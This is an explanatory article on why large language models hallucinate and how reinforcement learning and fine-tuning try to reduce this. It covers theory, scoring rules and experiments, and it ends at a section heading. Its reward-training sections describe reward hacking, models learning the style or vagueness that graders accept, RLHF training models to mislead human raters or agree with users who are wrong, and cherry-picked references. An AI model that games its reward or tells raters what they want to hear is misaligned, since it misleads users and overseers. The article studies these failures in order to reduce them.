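# Reinforcement learning and adversarial fine-tuning to reduce hallucinations in large language models

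## What are hallucinations, and how is a language model trained after pretraining?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. A hallucination is a plausible statement by the model that is false or that its source text does not support. The term is loosely borrowed from psychology, and some computer scientists dislike it because it suggests that software perceives things. Developers can try to reduce hallucinations without changing the model, for example by letting it search the web or by comparing several of its answers. Two other families of methods change the model by training it further. Reinforcement learning scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model against a second model, which learns to tell good answers from generated ones.

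In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew the date. Over three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three dates were wrong. Unlike a spelling mistake, an error like "15 June" can't be spotted just by reading it, and someone who asked only once would have no second date to compare it with.

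### False about the world, or unfaithful to a document

Researchers usually sort hallucinations by what they conflict with. The invented birthday is an extrinsic hallucination, a false statement about the world that the model produced from what it retained in training. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with material in the prompt or adds something the material does not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a model summarizing it writes that the regulator rejected the vaccine, the hallucination is intrinsic. A model that writes, without a source document, that hunters wiped out the "Parisian Tiger" in 1885 has produced an extrinsic hallucination, since no such animal existed.

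An intrinsic hallucination can even be true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a prompt containing the claim that Google was founded in 2001 and a model that answers 1998. The year is correct, but the answer is wrong for a user who wanted to know what was in the document. Intrinsic hallucinations can also occur when the prompt contains no document. Kalai and colleagues classify miscounting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" as intrinsic, an error DeepSeek-V3 made in all ten trials.

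Papers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps an older usage, in which intrinsic statements contradict a source document and extrinsic ones add material that nobody can check against it. An unsupported extra sentence in a summary is therefore extrinsic under the survey's definition, but intrinsic under the one Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use in *HalluLens*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

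Bang and colleagues also define hallucination differently from Kalai and colleagues, who use the term for plausible falsehoods. Bang and colleagues call a statement an extrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data, whether or not it is false. In their example, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 is asked late in 2024 about the most recent Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. The answer was out of date, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it was consistent with the training data, so they call it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. Under Kalai and colleagues' definition, it would be a hallucination.

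*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the definition of hallucination determines what a benchmark measures. The definition also affects the choice of remedy. Bang and colleagues note that declining to answer lets a model avoid the hallucination without gaining any knowledge, while access to newer documents gives it that knowledge. Still, a grader with a current answer key will mark "Tokyo" wrong under either definition, and scores on short factual questions usually reflect the plain sense of the word, a false answer.

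### From predicting words to answering questions

We can use the birthday question to follow a model through its training. The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous collection of text. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. The probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities, and pretraining minimises the average negative logarithm of this probability.

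*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". The model has seen many sentences of this form and has learned that a date follows. If the training text never mentions this birthday, it contains no pattern from which to work out the date, so the model spreads the probability over many dates, any of which makes a fluent sentence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, stresses that the model sees only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking sentences as true or false.

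After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it is given. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in its training text. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described what became the classic sequence of fine-tuning steps, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

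Their first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers trained the model on about 13,000 prompts to reproduce example answers that a team of 40 contractors had written. The objective is almost the same as in pretraining. The model learns to assign high probability to each token of the example answer, given the question and the tokens before it. For the birthday question, an example answer might be only the right date in the requested format.

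Such an example teaches the model this one date, and also that a question about a birthday calls for a date. Only the second lesson carries over to people whose birthdays the model has never seen. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize ordinary SFT for training a model to always provide an answer, even when the model is unsure. A developer can write "I don't know" into some of the examples, but someone must first find out which questions this particular model cannot answer.

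### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers for the model to copy. The model writes its own answers, each one receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The language model being trained is called the policy, and is treated as a probability distribution over possible answers. For the birthday question, it might answer 15 June with a probability of 10%, 3 July with 8%, "I don't know" with 5%, and so on for other dates.

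Rewards come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and a reward model learns to predict their judgement. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. They trained the reward model on these rankings, then used it to score the policy's answers to a further 31,000 prompts without human labels. *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes the usual way to build a reward model, in which developers take the model after SFT, remove its final layer, and train it to output a single number for a question and an answer. That number predicts what people would prefer, so on a factual question such as someone's birthday, it can be no better than the checking those people did.

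The other source is a verifier, a program or model that checks the answer. For the birthday question, it compares the model's date with a stored one and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Training with these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It doesn't rely on human graders' opinions, but it works only when the right answer is known.

Neither source is perfect, and training finds the imperfections. If a reward model happens to favour long answers, the policy will drift towards length. Reward hacking is the name for raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The standard precaution is the KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), a cost for moving far from the model's starting distribution. In RLHF it enters the reward directly:

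adjusted reward = reward − β × log(probability of the answer under the current policy ÷ its probability under the starting model)

In practice, the software computes this penalty token by token, and the starting model is usually the one produced by SFT. Suppose training has raised the probability of "15 June" from 10% to 50%. The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, so with β at 0.1 the answer's reward falls by 0.16. A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. The penalty only discourages departures from the starting model, so if that model already tends to guess, it isn't penalized for continuing to do so.

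What remains is to turn rewards into changes in the model. Much recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer receives an advantage, which measures how it did against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

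Suppose the model answers the birthday question four times and produces the right date, two wrong dates and one "I don't know", with a reward of 1 for the right date and 0 for everything else. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right date gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three answers get −0.58 each, so this reward penalizes "I don't know" as much as a wrong date. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right answer and lowers it for the tokens in the others, with a limit on the size of each update.

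If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero.) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. One right answer among 64 would get an advantage of about 7.9, against 1.0 for each right answer if half of them were right. That emphasis may be useful for a proof that the model found once in 64 attempts, but a birthday that it guessed correctly once in 64 attempts would get the same boost.

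Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two common alternatives to GRPO. PPO, which Ouyang and colleagues used, limits its updates in the same way as GRPO but measures an answer against the prediction of a separately trained value model instead of the average of a group. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* justifies dropping it mainly by the memory this saves. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the training objective, which keeps the advantages simple to compute. DPO, as *InstructionCP* (2024) summarises it, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

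In all of these methods, the standard for judging outputs normally stays fixed while the policy trains. In a generative adversarial network, a design that researchers first used in 2014 to produce images, the standard changes during training too. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator learns to tell them apart from real ones. The two train in alternation, the generator to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real, and the discriminator on the generator's latest samples. With language, the generator is the language model, and the discriminator may learn to distinguish its answers from reference answers, or sound reasoning steps from faulty ones. On the birthday question, a discriminator can identify "15 June" as factually wrong only if it has information about the correct date. If the reference answers happen to be shorter or more formal than the generated ones,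 the discriminator can separate them by style alone, and the generator will then learn to match that style rather than to give the correct date.

### Counting errors

To measure whether this training helps, researchers usually sort a model's responses to short questions with one right answer into three categories. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which presented a widely used set of 4,326 short factual questions, labels them correct, incorrect and not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The abstention rate is the share that it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". The hallucination rate is the share that it answers incorrectly. The three rates add up to 100%, so accuracy alone does not show how many of the remaining questions the model declined and how many it got wrong.

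| Test | Model | Accuracy | Abstention rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| CRAG | Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | 24.3% | 0% | 75.7% |
| CRAG | Qwen2.5-7B after TruthRL | 24.9% | 66.4% | 8.7% |

OpenAI published the upper pair of rows, which compares two of its 2025 models. o4-mini is slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. However, the two models may differ in many ways besides their willingness to abstain. The lower pair, from Wei and colleagues, is a cleaner comparison because both rows start with the same small open model and differ in the training it received afterwards. These models were tested on CRAG, another factual question-answering benchmark, without looking anything up. Their abstention rates are calculated by subtracting the accuracy and hallucination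 rates from 100%. Their accuracy is the same to within a percentage point, but their hallucination rates differ by a factor of almost nine.

Of the questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered on this test, it got 26 wrong for every 22 right, so a definite answer from it was still more likely to be wrong than right. Its hallucination rate is low because it answers less often. For the Qwen model, about a quarter of the definite answers were wrong after TruthRL, compared with three quarters after SFT, which is a larger improvement in the answers that people would act on.

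A model can also achieve a hallucination rate of zero by always saying "I don't know", but it would be useless. Wei and colleagues therefore combine the measures into a truthfulness score, which by default is accuracy minus hallucination rate, with abstentions counting as zero. On the figures in the table, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, so both would rank below a model that always abstains, which scores 0. Whether this ranking is fair depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, because the score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one.

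Long answers do not fit this scheme. A page-long biography may contain nineteen correct statements and one wrong birthday, and it would be strange to label the whole page "incorrect". The common approach is to break the answer into separate claims, check each one against a source, and report the share that are supported, which for that biography is 95%. This score does not account for how much the model said, so two safe sentences about the same person would score 100%. When the source is a document in the prompt, annotators can mark the hallucinated words in the answer, as they did for RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers written from retrieved documents. Kalai and colleagues (2026) cite answers with several vague claims as a reason why hallucination is hard to define and measure.

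Human graders assessed InstructGPT, but people are slow and expensive, so an automatic judge now usually does the grading. For short answers, the judge tends to be another language model, which receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns one of the three verdicts. The code for the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, grades answers this way, using the grading prompt from SimpleQA. Errors in the answer key lead to errors in grading. Bang and colleagues found incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA, a popular test of common misconceptions, and a model that answers those questions correctly loses the point. Grading faults matter more when this kind of judge supplies the reward during training, because the model learns to give the answers the judge accepts. If the judge accepts "some time in autumn" where the key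 has an exact date, the model will learn to give vague dates.

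## Why does a trained model guess instead of saying it does not know?

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai even though the prompt told it to answer only if it knew the date. Kalai and colleagues proposed an explanation for such guesses in a September 2025 preprint and published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to fill gaps in its information with plausible guesses. Later training could correct this, but developers compare models on tests that score guessing higher than answering "I don't know". Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also add errors, because a model trained on facts that are new to it may start to get familiar facts wrong.

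### Writing true statements and recognising them

Writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Someone who can't pick the right birthday out of 365 dates can't reliably write it down either. Kalai and colleagues make this idea precise by using the language model as a classifier, a program that in this case sorts statements into valid ones and errors.

The classifier faces a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn from the same distribution as the pretraining text, and half are errors, with every possible error equally likely. It labels a statement valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors). Otherwise it labels the statement an error. The theorem links the errors in the model's own writing to the mistakes of this classifier:

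error rate of the model's text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration in a weak sense. It is the gap between the share of the pretraining text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own text that does.

For one person's birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so the classifier labels all 365 dates as errors. It misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date has a probability above the threshold, so δ is zero and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is almost exactly the bound.

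The proof deals separately with errors that the classifier accepts and valid statements that it rejects. The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. Each error makes up only half of 1/364 of the test, so the model writes accepted errors at least twice as often as they appear there. The classifier rejects a valid statement when the model gives it too little probability, even though the pretraining text contains it. A calibrated model gives statements below the threshold the same total probability as the pretraining text does. Valid statements can take up only a little of this total, at most 1/364 each, and the rest goes to errors.

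Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions of the training text, and training usually makes such simple adjustments.

The bound matters only where the classifier does badly. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can distinguish "Greetings" from "Greatings" and rarely misspells words. Some classifiers fail because they use the wrong kind of model. The language models of the 1980s predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and it will be wrong at least half the time. Birthdays are hard for any model because there is no pattern to learn.

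### Why facts that appear once matter

Einstein's birthday appears many times in a large text collection, and models seldom get it wrong. Other people's birthdays may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once. They show that a calibrated model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts like these is at least roughly the singleton rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the pretraining text appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

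The share of facts seen only once in training predicts the error rate, even though a model could memorise those facts, because it indicates how much the training text lacks. The proof by Kalai and colleagues builds on a method associated with Alan Turing for estimating this "missing mass". Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, 20 of them the only one of their species on the list. Turing's method puts the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species at about 20%. Similarly, a singleton rate of 20% suggests that about a fifth of future birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. If it answers those questions with a date, it will nearly always be wrong.

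With at least 99% probability, the full bound for birthdays is:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and the correction is large when N is small. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible in this setting.

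The theorem assumes an artificial setting in which the training text contains no errors, later questions come from the same distribution as those in training, and each question has a single correct answer that can be written in only one way. The correct answer must also be random and independent of the answers to all other questions. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when the training text contains errors or when a fact can be written in several ways. Relaxing the independence assumption could reduce hallucination. For example, a person's name often gives a clue to their nationality, so a guess about nationality can do much better than chance.

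The singleton rate also fails to explain some well-known hallucinations. Books and articles are usually cited in many places, yet models have often invented references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing titles. For the facts the theorem does cover, they cite experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

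### Is hallucination unavoidable?

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala, presents an earlier version of this theory. In a summary of the 2025 preprint, however, Kalai and colleagues say it is a common misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

The two positions are compatible because the theorem limits only calibrated models. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors. If nearly all the answers to such questions in the pretraining text are dates, this model is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, with δ close to 1, and the bound falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues write that models should be poorly calibrated in this sense after further training. Adding abstentions to the pretraining text would not be enough, because the theorem already allows for many of them.

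The disagreement therefore depends on what "unavoidable" means. A model that only imitates its pretraining text will hallucinate about arbitrary facts. A model that answers every question will also make errors, since some questions have no available answer. A model that may abstain can avoid hallucinating altogether, but to remain useful it must abstain on the right questions. The theorem doesn't show how to train such a model or how many correct answers would be lost in doing so.

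### How test scores reward guessing

Under accuracy grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing can't lower the score. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Kalai and colleagues prove that under any such grading scheme, abstaining is never the best response, however uncertain the model is.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests from well-known leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses language models to grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an answer that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented details.

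Kalai and colleagues also ran their own SimpleQA comparison, in which GPT-5-mini again gave fewer correct answers than o4-mini (16.0% against 20.6%) but far fewer wrong ones (20.8% against 76.8%). When they told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary test was therefore due to abstaining, not to having less information than o4-mini.

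Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy tests perpetuate hallucination because developers use test scores to choose training data and methods. The scoring arithmetic clearly rewards guessing, but the effect of this incentive on actual models is harder to establish, and the paper does not measure it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test, so accuracy can't have been the only consideration.

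### Penalties for wrong answers

A long-established remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a test's designers want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t. They can give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. A model with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

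This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. If a model is 80% likely to be right, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. With this penalty, the random birthday guess has an expected score of about −2.99. The truthfulness score that Wei and colleagues use for TruthRL corresponds to a penalty of 1 and therefore a threshold of 50%.

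The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each question includes the rules for scoring errors and abstentions. They would add these rules to the main tests, because developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test while most leaderboards still reward guessing. A good model would guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain more as the stated penalty rises.

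A February 2026 experiment tested a simple consistency check on four models to see what different scoring rules would encourage. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The model kept its first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The table gives the average score per question without and with the check.

| Model | Accuracy | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated in the question |
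|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score, whether or not the question mentioned the penalty. Stating the penalty also raised all four models' scores, even without the check.

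Kalai and colleagues report that models score higher with the check under open rubrics, even when errors carry no penalty. But in the no-penalty condition, they used a version of the check that chose the better of two answers and never abstained, so that result is little evidence about abstention. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by always abstaining. Stating the penalty evidently doesn't ensure that a model can judge when to answer.

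The paper also acknowledges that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model could do well on open rubrics and still guess too much in ordinary conversation. The paper's three categories of correct, incorrect and abstaining leave out hedged replies such as "I would guess 15 June". Other researchers have used similar rewards for abstention during training, which tests the idea more directly than changing the prompt.

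### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Researchers had long suspected that SFT on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* using Google's PaLM 2-S.

The researchers first identified which facts were unfamiliar to the model. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If all 170 answers were wrong, they labelled the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested each resulting model on other questions without letting it look anything up.

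The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned all of them, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. A simple equation describes the relationship:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned, as a share of the training set) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned, as a share of the training set)

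If half the training set is unknown to the model, its accuracy should be about 41% once it has learned only the known half. Learning the unknown half too should lower accuracy to about 36%. The equation accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy, and a similar pattern appeared on question types that were not in the fine-tuning data.

The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown to the model. Between the best stopping point and 50 passes, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% on the whole test, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly. Gaps in the pretraining text can't explain the errors on those questions, because the model could answer them before this training.

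Even accurate training text can have this effect. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, to write short biographies. Of the claims in them, 39.1% were correct when the model worked by itself and 55.4% when it could consult retrieved documents. Yet after SFT on the more accurate biographies, the model scored only 35.7% without the documents, compared with 37.9% after SFT on the biographies it had written unaided.

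Direct preference optimisation (DPO) made the difference much larger. When the preferred biographies came from the model with retrieved documents and the rejected ones from the model without them, the score fell to 23.5%, with about 35 errors per biography. When both came from the unaided model and a fact-checker chose between them, the score rose to 41.6%. Lin and colleagues think the first score was lower probably because the retrieved documents contained facts unknown to the model, so training on biographies based on them encouraged it to state things it had not learned.

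FLAME is a fine-tuning method that avoids teaching the model new facts. For instructions that call for factual answers, it trains the model on answers the model generated before fine-tuning. For other instructions, such as requests for a story, it uses answers written by people. A DPO stage then uses separate preference pairs for factual accuracy and for following instructions. On Llama-2 70B, standard SFT gave a biography score of 44.7% and about 27 errors per biography, while the FLAME version gave 49.5% and about 20 errors. After DPO, the scores were 42.3% for the standard version and 47.9% for FLAME. On general instructions, an automatic judge preferred FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time, so the gain in accuracy did not seem to reduce helpfulness.

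A later replication supports only part of this result. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained the 70B models, using substitutes for the original reward models and for a judge that was no longer available. Their FLAME model scored 54.2% on biographies, above the 47.9% in the original, but the judge preferred its answers to those of the standard model only 37.7% of the time. They also applied FLAME and four other methods to the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, apart from two results on long answers, found no significant improvement over the starting model. Its developer had already fine-tuned that model, so this part of the study does not repeat FLAME's original comparison with standard SFT.

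### Why old facts get lost

Learning new facts does not have to damage old ones this much. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier experiment with newer open models. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had reliably gotten right before. Accuracy on these other facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

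A developer who doesn't need the model to learn new facts can update only its attention layers, the parts that carry information between words. Trained this way, the model learned just 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. To teach the model new facts, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a frozen copy, and then trained on both known and unknown facts while penalizing departures from the copy's output probabilities. This penalty works much like the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The model learned nearly as many new facts as before, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points.

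Both remedies also helped with more ordinary training data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, accuracy on familiar facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with standard SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Models trained with self-distillation followed instructions slightly better than those trained with standard SFT, while those with attention-only training did slightly worse.

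To find out why the old facts were lost, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names combined from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. At 10,000 new facts, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the researchers made the codes more like names.

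Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory in which similar names have similar internal representations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, roughly in proportion to how much the two representations overlap. After enough such changes, "Greece" can score higher than "Italy". Learning a fact about a random code barely changes the answer for Milan because their representations overlap little. Kaplan and colleagues present this as a qualitative account, which predicts which facts will degrade more but not by how much.

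These results are evidence against the idea that the losses come from the model learning, in general, to answer without knowing. The codes and the name-like places were equally unfamiliar, so that should have caused similar losses in both cases. However, Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model previously got right, so their tests show how a model loses facts but not how it responds to questions it could never answer. A model could keep every fact it learned in pretraining and still invent an answer when asked for a birthday it had never seen.

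## What did training on human preferences do to factual errors?

The first models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made up less information than the models they started from. But people can only reward answers that seem right to them, and there is evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident and more likely to agree with a user who is wrong.

### How preferences become a reward

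In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict people's choices between answers, such as "15 June" and "I'm not sure". It turns the rewards of two answers, A and B, into a prediction with this formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If answers A and B have the same reward, the predicted probability that a contractor prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is one point higher, it is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to maximize the probability of the contractors' actual choices. Ouyang and colleagues saved time by having contractors rank four to nine outputs together, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to earn higher scores from the reward model.

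This procedure depends entirely on the contractors for factual accuracy. They have to know the right date or look it up, and then prefer it. A contractor who has never heard of Adam Tauman Kalai may well choose "15 June" because it at least answers the question. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long-winded or flattering.

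More information about what is true can be lost before it reaches the policy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and to save money OpenAI usually had only one of them judge each comparison. The reward model correctly predicted the choices of contractors outside its training data about 70% of the time. The instructions also mattered, because the model was trained and evaluated on slightly different priorities. OpenAI put helpfulness first during training, but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

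### InstructGPT and answers with citations

InstructGPT made up information less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the prompt. Contractors found invented information in 21% of its outputs, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Human feedback is unusually well suited to these tasks because contractors can check the output against the source text.

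The result on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, is harder to interpret. The paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, while the results section describes the improvements as small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. GPT-3 had neither SFT nor RLHF, so these comparisons don't show how much of the change came from training on human preferences.

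InstructGPT also hedged unnecessarily. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. The reward model may have learned to score hedging highly even on questions with obvious answers.

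Two other early projects tried to make the contractors' job easier by having the model quote its sources. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write an answer from them. It also trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. In the best system, the fine-tuned model wrote 64 answers and the reward model chose one, without any reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

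*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system built at DeepMind. Its software forced the quotations to match the retrieved page word for word, so the model could not invent them. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to establish it. The table gives the share of answers that passed both tests, first when the model generated one answer per question and then when the reward model picked one from 64 (or from 16, for the reinforcement learning model on ELI5).

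| Questions | SFT, single answer | Reinforcement learning, single answer | SFT, picked answer | Reinforcement learning, picked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (short facts) | 50.4% | 60.9% | 80.0% | 74.8% |
| ELI5 (explanations) | 36.4% | 46.3% | 57.9% | 66.9% |

The test sets contained only 115 and 121 questions, with margins of error of about six to eight points, so the difference between 80.0% and 74.8% is weak evidence. Picking from many answers clearly helped, though. WebGPT showed the same pattern. Compared with the SFT model's answers, people preferred WebGPT's picked answers 68% of the time and the reinforcement learning model's answers only 58% of the time. Much of the benefit of human preferences in these systems came from filtering the output of a policy that still wrote bad answers.

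GopherCite's policy had learned to answer every question, but the researchers also used the reward model to filter its answers, replacing any that scored below a threshold with "I don't know." When the system declined a little under a third of the questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose to 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5.

A quotation makes it easier to check what a source claims, but the source may be wrong. GopherCite showed no improvement on TruthfulQA, which Menick and colleagues attribute to the difference between being supported by some document and being true. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on the same benchmark, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. But it could also tell a user, based on an unreliable web page, that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training encourages a model to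 cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing. They believed that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 but did not test this directly, because their raters, who had also supplied the training signal, had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations.

### What happened to GPT-4's confidence

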